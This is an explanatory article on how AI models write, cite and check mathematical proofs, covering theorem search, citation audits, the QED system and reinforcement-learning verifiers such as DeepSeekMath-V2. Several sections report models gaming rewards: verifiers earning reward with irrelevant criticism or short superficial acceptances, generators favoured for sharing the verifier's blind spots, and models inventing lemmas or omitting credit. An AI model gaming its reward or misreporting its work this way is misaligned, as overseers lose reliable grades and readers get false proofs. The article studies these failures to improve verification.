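Without retrieval, R1 bounded the probability of a deviation of size ε at stage n by an expression of the form exp(−cε²μₙ). If these bounds have a finite sum, the result follows from a standard theorem. R1 wrote that the sum is finite because μₙ grows at least in proportion to n, provided λₙ "does not decay too rapidly". The exercise doesn't include this condition. If λₙ = 1/n, then μₙ is roughly ln n and the bound is roughly n raised to the power −cε², whose sum is infinite when ε is small.

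The search found a textbook theorem about counting how many events in a sequence occur. Its proof contains the remark that "we have to take subsequences". R1 adapted this idea in a new proof, which the graders marked correct.

The argument looks only at certain stages. Let n(k) be the first n for which μₙ ≥ k². By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds large deviations by the variance, the probability that Sₙ/μₙ differs from 1 by more than ε at stage n(k) is at most 1/(ε²k²). These bounds do have a finite sum, so the ratio tends to 1 along the chosen stages. Since Sₙ and μₙ never decrease, the ratio at any stage in between satisfies

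S_{n(k)} / μ_{n(k+1)} ≤ Sₙ / μₙ ≤ S_{n(k+1)} / μ_{n(k)}

and both ends tend to 1 if μ_{n(k+1)}/μ_{n(k)} does. For events this is automatic, because each one adds at most 1 to the mean. A single Poisson variable can have a huge mean, so a word-for-word copy of the textbook proof would leave a gap. One way to close it is to split every variable with a mean above 1 into a sum of independent Poisson variables with smaller means.

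The textbook's theorem is not about Poisson variables, so its statement alone would not have solved the exercise. R1 needed the method, which appears only in the proof. Yang and colleagues therefore credit "retrieved proofs rather than just theorems" for the improvement. This is plausible, but establishing it would require giving the models the same passages with the proofs removed, and they did not do that.

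The closest comparison in the Dual RAG experiments measured how much of the relevant text the search found, not how well the model wrote. It separated probability exercises that need only a known theorem from those that need a proof technique. With eight passages, Dual RAG raised the share of relevant text found from 47% to 74% for the theorem exercises and from 62% to 100% for the technique exercises. Dual RAG is therefore good at finding techniques, but how much a proof helps the model beyond the theorem's statement alone has not been measured.

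Yang and colleagues also tried a research problem about learning from partial feedback that was open until late 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro received papers that the system had found online. It took a lemma from one paper and the structure of its proof from another, and experts judged the proof essentially correct but in need of minor adjustments. They considered the problem only moderately hard, and retrieval did not significantly improve results on problems that needed a new kind of argument.

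### Searching millions of theorems

The theorem a proof needs may be a minor lemma in a paper whose title doesn't mention it. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that indexes each theorem separately. A model writes a short description of every theorem in plain English, and the engine searches these descriptions instead of the formulas. With one small embedding model, this raised the share of searches that found the target theorem in the top 20 results from 9% to 25%.

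Three mathematicians wrote 111 queries describing theorems from memory. The full system listed the right theorem in its top 20 for 45% of the queries, compared with 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and 20% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. Some of the chatbots' misses were correct theorems cited with the wrong theorem number. Even after reranking, the right theorem came first for only 19% of queries, so a developer who gives a model only the top result will usually give it the wrong theorem. This scoring may be too strict for proof writing, where a different theorem can also work. *Re$^2$Math* (2026), which tests finding the outside result that fills a gap in a research proof, accepts any source whose theorem is sufficient.

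A theorem taken out of its paper can also lack definitions the model needs. If it begins "let R be as above", the model can't tell whether it applies. To fix this, *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps which statements depend on which earlier ones, then rewrites each statement to include the definitions it needs. Its library has 8.07 million statements from journals and textbooks, but the paper reports no measurements of search accuracy.

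Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, used Rethlas, a proof-writing agent that included an earlier version of Matlas, on an open question in algebra. D. D. Anderson had asked in 2014 whether a property of certain rings called weak quasi-completeness implies the stronger property of quasi-completeness. A first search led the agent to a simpler goal, finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. It then searched for a statement that would meet this goal if true, that such a ring exists with one particular quotient. This turned up research on how a ring relates to its completion, and further reading led to a theorem by Jensen that made a counterexample possible. The process took about 45 minutes, and a computer-checked proof later confirmed the answer.

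Rethlas has instructions to check that a theorem it finds applies and to read the theorem's proof for techniques it could reuse. It proved a separate result about algebraic groups, for which GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web page, produced a completely wrong proof. Search may have helped, but Rethlas also had a verifier, a memory and a different working procedure, and Ju and colleagues did not test it without the search engine.

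### Results that only look relevant

Similar wording is a poor guide to mathematical content. "Every continuous function on [0,1] is bounded" and "every continuous function on (0,1) is bounded" differ only in their brackets, but only the first is true. Conversely, the inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x is the same fact as the claim that a rectangle of area 1 has a perimeter of at least 4, though the two share almost no words.

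*MathNet* (2026) tests whether a search can find competition problems that are mathematically equivalent to a given one. According to *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), all 27 embedding models in that test ranked the right problem first less than 5% of the time, although it often appeared further down the list. Three of the models tested on solving problems did worse with the retrieved material than without it. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025), which studies proofs in Lamport's language for describing computer systems, likewise found that irrelevant parts of retrieved proofs occasionally confused the model.

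Reranking helps with this, and so can following the links mathematicians have made. In *Automating Mathematical Proof Generation Using Large Language Model Agents and Knowledge Graphs*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) linked ProofWiki's pages into a network of about 60,000 entries. Their system finds the pages most similar to the problem and, if the proof fails, tries again with neighbouring pages. On one set of competition problems, six models averaged 23% without retrieval, 26% with ordinary retrieval and 31% with the network. A proof counted only if its translation into Lean passed the computer's check, so some correct prose proofs were counted as failures. Each figure comes from a single run.

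### When the model already knows the book

A retrieved theorem adds little if the model already knows it. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why their large improvements in search led to smaller improvements in proofs. Their scores fit that explanation. R1 gained 24 points in topology, where it started at 64, but only 6 in high-dimensional probability, where it started at 90, although a score of 90 also has less room to rise.

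The best evidence on newer models comes from proofs written in Lean. In *LeanCat* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the hardest category theory problems unless it could search Lean's library. Search seemed to matter less by late 2026, when *AutoformBench* (2026) found that removing a library search tool barely changed the success rate on 72 problems. It also withheld the source textbook from Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and attributed the outcome to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics, which suggests that losing the textbook made little difference. Because the two benchmarks contain different problems, comparing them doesn't show how quickly the benefit is shrinking.

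Specialised research is different, because a result may appear only once in a model's training data or not at all. Alexander and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether certain limits of elliptic surfaces, a type of geometric object, always keep their structure as a family of curves. Without the theorem search engine, the model gave a confident but incorrect argument that they do. With it, the model found papers describing exceptions and answered correctly, citing theorems by number. This was a single question, but models in late 2026 are most likely to need to look up published results for questions of this kind.

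## How are the citations in a generated proof checked, and what do the checks find?

A model that has searched the literature can cite a theorem by author, title and number. These details give a checker something to look up, but a citation can go wrong in several ways. Take the false claim about continuous functions on (0,1) again, this time with a calculus textbook as the source for the extreme value theorem. A checker should ask, in this order:

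1. Does the source exist? The model may have made up the textbook.
2. Does the source contain the theorem? The textbook may be real, but the cited page may be about infinite series.
3. Does the proof quote the theorem exactly? The quotation may leave out the word "closed".
4. Do the theorem's conditions hold here? The quotation may be perfect, but (0,1) is not a closed interval.
5. Does the literature already contain the result that the proof presents as new? A model might announce as a discovery that continuous functions on [0,1] are bounded.

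A program can often check whether a source exists by looking it up, and whether a quotation is exact by comparing it with the source. Checking whether a cited result's conditions hold takes mathematical reasoning. To find out whether a result is new, the checker has to search works the proof doesn't cite, however accurate its references are.

### Looking up the reference

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used a simple lookup to check the citations in their eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model extracts each citation, and a program searches for it on arXiv, a website where mathematicians post preprints. The program counts the citation as verified if one of the top three results shares an author's surname with it, or if about half the words in the titles match.

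The program found a match for 16 of the 22 citations. Five of the six unmatched ones came from the three proofs on topology, the subject in which First Proof's mathematicians had caught models inventing lemmas. An unmatched citation may still be real, since the work could be a book or an old paper that isn't on arXiv.

The matches are also hard to interpret, because a shared surname is a lenient test. The proofs on representation theory cited real work by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, but the program matched these citations to an unrelated preprint and, in one case, to a paper on gravitational waves. It also accepted a reference that gave the topologist Ravenel the wrong initials. A made-up paper by a real mathematician could easily pass too. The figure of 16 out of 22 therefore doesn't measure how many citations are accurate, or whether the sources contain the theorems.

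A stricter lookup risks rejecting genuine sources. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) told its GPT-5.4 grader to put nonexistent sources in the same category as unpopular ones that a search doesn't immediately find. That was reasonable because the generator had instructions to use only well-known theorems. But a research proof may need an obscure lemma, and even Alexander and colleagues' theorem search engine often missed the right theorem, so failing to find a theorem is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

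### Premises that cite nothing

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a second audit for unproved premises that a proof presents as common knowledge. A program finds every sentence with a phrase such as "well known", "standard argument", "fundamental result" or "clearly". It sends each one, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to a smaller Gemini model. The model confirms the problem if the argument depends on a non-trivial claim in the sentence and the visible text gives neither a proof nor a citation for it.

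The program picked out six sentences in the eight proofs. The model confirmed five of them and crashed on the sixth, which concerned an elementary fact. The manual reading had found an unsupported premise in every proof, and it supported all five confirmations. But the five sentences came from only four of the proofs, so the audit missed half of the faulty proofs.

None of the four missed premises came with a telltale phrase. In one proof, the model expanded a power of a shifted random field using ordinary algebra, although in three dimensions the formula needs correction terms. In another, it misapplied the formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika to a modified integral. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee expect that checking the conditions of every named theorem would have caught three of the four, but they did not build such a check.

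Five correct flags out of five is weak evidence of reliability. If the audit's flags were right only 60% of the time, it would still get five in a row about 8% of the time. All eight proofs were faulty, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the audit would wrongly flag a good one. It might do so whenever the justification for a claim appears a page earlier, outside the 300 characters the model is given.

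Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that retrieval would not have fixed any of the eight proofs. This goes beyond their evidence, since they did not test retrieval, and a model that had read a paper on the two probability measures might not have made its false claim about them. They are right, though, that supplying sources doesn't force a model to cite one for every claim.

### QED's checks

A developer can impose that requirement by rejecting any proof that doesn't document its sources in a fixed format. An, Ye and colleagues built such a rule into *QED*, their open-source proof-writing system. They designed the system to address seven failures they had seen in research-level proofs by leading models.

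| Failure | QED's countermeasure |
|---|---|
| A model checks a proof in the session in which it wrote it, and tends to accept its own arguments | The verifier works in a separate session and sees only the problem and the proof |
| The proof cites invented or misstated theorems | The proof must quote each theorem, and a verifier compares the quotation with the source |
| The proof explains easy steps at length and skips the hardest | The generator must tag the hardest original steps and write them out in full |
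| The model changes strategy whenever a step is difficult | One agent plans the proof and another writes it |
| A verifier that checks everything at once misses serious errors | Verification has two stages |
| The proof solves an altered, easier problem | A verifier compares the two statements word by word |
| A single model has blind spots | Several models can work in parallel |

For each cited result, the generator must give the exact statement, the source and its location, and an argument that every condition holds. The verifier then checks that the web address works, that the title and authors match, that the statement appears at the given location, that the quotation is word for word, and that the proof applies the result correctly. These checks cover every question in the list above except whether the result is new. Requiring an exact quotation could make the verifier reject a harmless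 paraphrase, but it also helps the verifier catch an omitted condition, such as the word "closed".

The tags are for gaps in the model's own reasoning. Every nontrivial proof needs at least one passage tagged as a key original step, which must spell out every bound and case without words such as "clearly". The verifier flags any difficult step that has no tag and any routine step that the generator has padded out and tagged. The tags address a fault that Yuen (2026) describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He complains that an AI-generated proof building on his work explained the routine setup at length, then introduced the crucial construction as if it were obvious.

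The verifier first checks the proof's structure. It compares the theorem with the original problem, makes sure that the proof is more than a sketch or a literature survey, and checks the citations. The proof must also set out its goals as a tree, in which each condition of a cited theorem is a separate goal. Only a proof that passes this stage goes on to detailed verification. There, the verifier records the justification and dependencies of each assertion and marks it as pass, fail or uncertain. In the mode for harder problems, if a proof fails, another agent decides whether to rewrite it, revise the plan or start again.

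### What QED's results can show

Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects, and QED solved five of them for about $50 to $1,000 each. The success rate applies only to this collection, since ten of the projects came from one probabilist and several were famous open problems. For one of the five, QED first gave a degenerate solution, which showed the experts that their constraints were too weak. QED produced the final result only after they strengthened the problem. None of the five successes used the countermeasure of running several models on the same problem, so it can't explain them.

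Across the 18 projects, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and the experts upheld all 17. (There are more accepted proofs than solved projects because a project can contain several problems.) This is encouraging, especially because An and colleagues had seen more false accepts in their earliest attempts when the same model wrote and checked the proofs. The improvement could come from the structured checks or from better models.

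Seventeen proofs is a small sample. If one in ten of the proofs this verifier accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would still all be correct about one time in six. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the proofs as independent, and one project in fluid dynamics alone involved twelve related problem statements. We also can't tell from this result how often the verifier rejects correct proofs. An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected candidates, some of which may have been correct.

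They also removed parts of QED and ran it again on two probability problems. Without the citation format, the generator cited theorems without stating them precisely, and sometimes misstated one so badly that it no longer applied. Without the citation verifier, one attempt relied on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes. Without the tags, the generator proved the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. Each part was meant to prevent the kind of failure that occurred without it, which is some evidence that the design works. But the full system had already solved both problems, so the choice of problems favoured it, and two problems are too few to show how often each part matters.

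Citation checks worked less well in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), where expert referees graded 39 solutions by four AI systems to research problems with unpublished answers. The referees saw many citation failures, even though the software built around the models tried to check citations.

### When a correct citation misleads

A correct citation can make a bad step more convincing, and a misapplied theorem with a genuine source could pass both of Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's audits. The lookup passes any citation it can match to a paper, and the model in the premise audit is instructed to clear a claim that comes with a citation.

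Human graders can be lenient about this too. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), an unrelated study of how to grade university-level proofs, Gemini 3.0 Pro answered a research-level problem in discrete mathematics by finding the right paper and summarising it without explaining its core idea. The expert grader wrote that this should not count as a proof, but gave it half marks because the problem was so hard.

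A checker can test separately whether a cited theorem applies. QED does this by making each of the theorem's conditions a separate goal, so a proof that used the extreme value theorem on (0,1) would have to show that (0,1) is closed, which is false. Barkallah and colleagues also have their verifier check conditions one at a time, and Sun's record of cited theorems keeps their exact wording available for such a check.

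In principle, this answers the objection, but someone still has to work out whether each condition holds. For the proof on representation theory, that means understanding how the modified integral behaves, which comparing sources cannot settle. The size of the benefit is also unknown, because An and colleagues removed their whole citation check and did not test the applicability part separately. A published theorem can also be false. The 100 papers in one of Barkallah and colleagues' tests contained 109 known errors, and an exact quotation would reproduce such an error.

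### Results that were already known

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when they gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. Other models had twice screened the conjectures and labelled them as open, but nine of the resulting proofs were for conjectures that a revised or later preprint had already settled. Three of those nine included an independent argument. Some other proofs followed almost immediately from known results. These figures are rough because the researchers were not specialists in the relevant fields and relied partly on a model's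 reviews.

In the first round, the model could search the web and had instructions to cite every outside result precisely and to report whether the conjecture was already settled. It made a median of 18 web searches per conjecture. Jenne and colleagues thought some responses focused too much on reviewing the literature and not enough on the problem, so they turned off web search for two further rounds on the unresolved conjectures.

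Responses contained an average of 3.3 citations in the first round and 2.8 and 2.2 in the later two, counting any explicit reference, accurate or not. The median was two in all three rounds. The kind of citation changed more than the number. About half of the first-round citations were to preprints, articles or other papers, whereas about 60% of the later ones were to named theorems. The model, the instructions and the search tool all changed after the first round, so these figures don't isolate the effect of asking for citations.

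### Logical support and credit

A citation can supply a premise that the proof doesn't establish, or it can credit the source of an idea. Deleting the citation leaves a gap in the argument only if it supplied a premise. Someone who reproduces a published proof in full doesn't need to cite it to support the argument, but should still credit the original author.

Models often fail to credit the work they build on. According to Jenne and colleagues, several solutions in the second First Proof batch had attribution failures that would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. In their own experiment, 7 of the 11 proofs from the third round built on earlier attempts given to the model but did not acknowledge them.

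In August 2026, a public dispute over credit followed OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced results from Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Critics objected to OpenAI's account of where the ideas came from, and to its statement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". They did not claim that the proofs were wrong, and OpenAI had formal versions of all ten arguments in Lean.

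One of the ten results improves the upper bounds on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University praised the result but criticised OpenAI's description of how the model found it. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) writes that OpenAI presented a step using the Mellin transform, a standard integral transform, as its first new idea. The step had appeared in a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote and OpenAI did not cite. A Google search for the key terms listed that paper first. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller calls the problem systematic and says it points to research misconduct.

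Another result is the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as desired. The proof depends on a theorem by Gábor Kun and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. The Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, says OpenAI's manuscript explicitly names both as principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, but he objected to the publicity because the relevant papers from 2016 and 2019 showed that work on the problem had not stalled.

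OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. In the announcement, OpenAI had argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, but it was discussing whether humans should claim authorship of an AI's proof, not whether the proof credited earlier work. Miller wrote on 16 August that he had still received no response.

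Miller argues that the model must have trained on the 2016 paper. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove copying, since a model could independently find a new use for a standard transform. OpenAI should have cited the paper either way, because the idea was already in print and easy to find. The charge of misconduct is harder to support because it depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and how carefully they looked, which a missing citation alone doesn't establish.

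Checkers can compare a proof only with sources they can see. In September, Thom publicly questioned whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the non-sofic proof, and said OpenAI had given him a misleading answer. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reported that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof now gives separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Thirty experts did the scoring for its third batch, released in October 2026.

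## How is a model trained to judge its own proofs?

Training a model requires grades for many thousands of proofs, far more than the one batch that thirty experts can grade, so developers need an automatic grader. If the model that writes the proofs can also learn to grade them, it can look for faults in its drafts and fix them before anyone reads them.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The model gets better at whatever raises the reward, so it may or may not get better at mathematics.

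### Rewards for answers and for steps

Developers first rewarded correct final answers, but a model can reach these by invalid arguments, and many theorems have no final answer. This reward also seems to teach a model little about checking proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a final-answer reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve 19,200 problems. The model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of their test proofs before this training and 48.3% after.

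A reward for each step carries more information than a reward for the final answer alone. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions, then used the labels to train a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step. It picked out correct solutions more reliably than a verifier trained only on final answers. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels, but its problems still have short answers.

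These labels are less useful for proofs. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, its score on their test proofs rose to 60.3%, but it did little better than chance at picking the best of several proofs for olympiad problems. Labels that stop at the first error can also miss a fatal error later in the proof, since the first may be a harmless slip in notation. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read every proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, which takes even more expert time.

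LeanPRM labels proof steps by checking them in Lean, without human annotators. A model writes each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. Every step before the first one that fails counts as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. This produced 152,000 labels, and Qwen3-4B scored 74.7% after the same amount of training on them. But the labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reread 30 supposedly faulty steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound, so a verifier trained on these labels sometimes learns to reject good steps.

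### A score and a loophole

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues used one score for the whole proof and a written analysis. They gathered 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap.

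The scoring instructions include an unusual rule about sources. If a proof cites a paper for a result, it must also prove that result, or it cannot score 1. This means the verifier doesn't have to look up citations, and it probably suits school olympiads, where solutions can usually be self-contained. But mathematicians normally cite deep published theorems without reproving them, and a research proof that did this would lose marks.

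The verifier reads a proof, writes its analysis and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. For a proof that the expert scored 0, the verifier earns 1 by answering 0, a half by answering 0.5, and nothing by answering 1.

This formula doesn't depend on the content of the verifier's analysis. Suppose a proof uses the extreme value theorem to claim that every continuous function on (0,1) is bounded, and the expert scored it 0. A verifier could object that the function might not be differentiable, give a score of 0 and receive the full reward. The objection is irrelevant, because the actual error is applying the theorem to an open interval. A generator that responded by assuming the function is differentiable would still have a false theorem, since 1/x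 is differentiable and unbounded on (0,1).

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found other problems with rewarding a verifier only for a correct yes-or-no verdict. Even a random guess earns that reward about half the time. Early in training, their verifiers mostly accepted proofs, and these acceptances were much shorter than rejections, which have to locate an error. One standard training formula gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more, which reinforced the short, superficial acceptances. Another formula weights every word equally, which led to long, repetitive responses. A 60–40 mixture of the two worked better.

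The same verifiers produced some responses full of repetitive loops and broken sentences that happened to end with the right verdict. Once training had rewarded a few of these, the verifier often degenerated within five to ten training steps. The researchers added a second model to disqualify such responses, but it checks only whether the text reads normally, so a fluent response describing an invented fault would still pass.

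### Checking the checker's criticism

Shao and colleagues closed their loophole with what they call meta-verification, a second check that judges the criticism itself. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then trained a model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and put its grade into the verifier's reward:

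R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here R_score is the old term 1 − |s′ − s| and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score now gets no reward if the meta-verifier grades the analysis 0. The complaint about differentiability would get no reward if the meta-verifier recognised it as irrelevant.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. These quality grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades had also been used to reward the verifier during training. The gain is probably real, but grades from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

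Kong and colleagues found that rewarding their verifier for its reasons also improved its verdicts somewhat. It rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, up from 67.3% with a reward for the verdict alone, and accepted about as many valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement is a handful of proofs at most. The model that judges the reasons only has to compare them with an expert's annotations of the proof, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The method therefore needs an expert to annotate every training proof.

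### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

With the verifier trained, Shao and colleagues could use its scores as the reward for a generator. They wanted the generator to judge its own work too, since it had tended to call its proofs correct whatever their faults. In training it therefore writes a proof Y followed by a self-analysis Z, which ends in a self-score s′. The verifier scores the proof, and also acts as meta-verifier and grades the self-analysis. The reward is

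R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z)

where R_Y = s is the verifier's score for the proof and R_meta(Z) is the quality of the self-analysis. R_Z is therefore the accuracy of the self-score times the quality of the self-analysis. The table gives the largest reward the formula allows in each case, assuming the right layout and a top grade for the self-analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
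|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A wrong proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 in its self-analysis, but it earns nothing if the generator scores it as correct. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 even if the self-analysis is very poor, so an accurate self-analysis can't make up for a wrong proof. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering, then report any that remain.

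The formula favors calling a proof correct even when the generator has only modest confidence in it. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. If the self-analysis gets the same grade either way, calling the proof correct adds 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 to the reward on average, and calling it wrong adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. A self-score of 1 could therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong.

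A more serious weakness is that the verifier, not a mathematician, assigns s. If the verifier overlooks the open interval and gives the bounded-function proof a 1, a generator that also overlooks it can earn the full reward, while one that spots the fault and scores itself 0 can earn at most 0.76. The reward therefore favours generators that miss the same errors as the verifier. The generator's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is true only for errors the verifier catches.

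### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its remaining errors get subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled examples to learn to catch them. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier's analyses to help human annotators, then automated the work:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a fault goes through m meta-verifications, and it stands if a majority of them confirm the fault.
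3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands in any analysis, it gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, and that more analyses give more chances to find it. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of catching a certain error, and the analyses are independent, at least one of eight will catch it about 83% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise the error at all, extra analyses add nothing. The proof gets a label of 1, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to accept the error.

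In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. In each round they trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined proof writing and judging, and the final model could do both.

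### What the trained model achieved

People graded some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results, and its own verifier graded the others.

| Test | Method | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Eight separate attempts per problem | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Up to eight attempts in sequence | Scores rose with more attempts | Its own verifier |
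| IMO 2025 | Large search | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Large search | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Large search | 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Large search | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO gold-medal system on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Mathematicians |

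The sequential test measured self-correction. In each of 32 runs per problem, the model wrote a proof and a self-analysis, then received both back with a request to fix the faults. This repeated until the model gave its proof a score of 1 or had made eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Choosing the proof with the highest self-score from the 32 runs gave a better result than this average, so the self-scores helped predict how the verifier would score a proof.

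It is harder to tell whether the proofs themselves improved, because a majority vote over 32 of the verifier's analyses decided which were correct, and training had rewarded the generator for earning high scores from that verifier and for predicting them. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini has the same problem, since neither had trained against DeepSeek's verifier.

For each problem, the large search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in total. Each round took the 64 best proofs and paired every one with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported a fault. The model wrote a new proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, and mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof.

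These human grades are the best evidence that the training worked. Across the three contests, the model fully solved 20 of 24 problems, and its Putnam score beat the best human score of 90. Its proofs for those 20 problems had each passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

The results don't show how much the self-analysis reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a generator trained without it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that dropped that reward from an otherwise similar design and still reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2026. The search method seems to carry over to other models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model using the method solved the first five problems of IMO 2025.

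A developer can also use a general-purpose model as the judge instead of a specially trained verifier. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this in *QED-Nano* (unrelated to the QED system), training a model with only four billion parameters. It first imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, and then practised on problems that each had their own marking scheme, which the judge applied. One scheme gives four points for proving that a sequence is bounded and two for proving that it eventually repeats. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could work on each problem for much longer. Qu and colleagues chose this approach partly because they wanted a fully open recipe, and DeepSeek had not released its training data or reward functions. To write such a marking scheme for an open problem, someone would need to know roughly how the proof will go.

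### Does learning to check make a model better at solving?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 only to judge their own answers. The problems called for short final answers, not proofs. Each model attempted each problem several times, and a program labeled the attempts by comparing their answers with the correct one. The model then earned a reward for correctly judging whether an attempt was right. Each training batch had equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, so a model couldn't do well by always approving.

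The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems, with the average length of a solution in tokens (words or word fragments).

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained only to check | Alternating between the two | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained only to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
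| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solutions did about as well on average as models trained to solve problems, and their solutions were much shorter. At every model size, alternating between the two kinds of training beat training only to solve, though by at most 2.5 points. For the largest model, the check-only and solve-only versions differed widely on some tests despite their similar averages. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the check-only version scored 74.7% and the solve-only version 70.9%. On the harder 2025 AIME contest, they scored 11.7% and 18.1%, respectively.

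Chen and colleagues also report that the benefit is one-way, since learning to solve didn't make the models better at checking. This is clear for the smallest model, whose accuracy at judging another model's solutions was about 46% both before and after it learned to solve, and 62% after it learned to check. It is not clear for the largest model, because training to solve raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as far as the 69.5% it reached by learning to check. The researchers tested nothing above seven billion parameters, so the asymmetry may disappear in larger models. The flat result for Qwen3-4B in *LeanPRM* does support the asymmetry for proofs.

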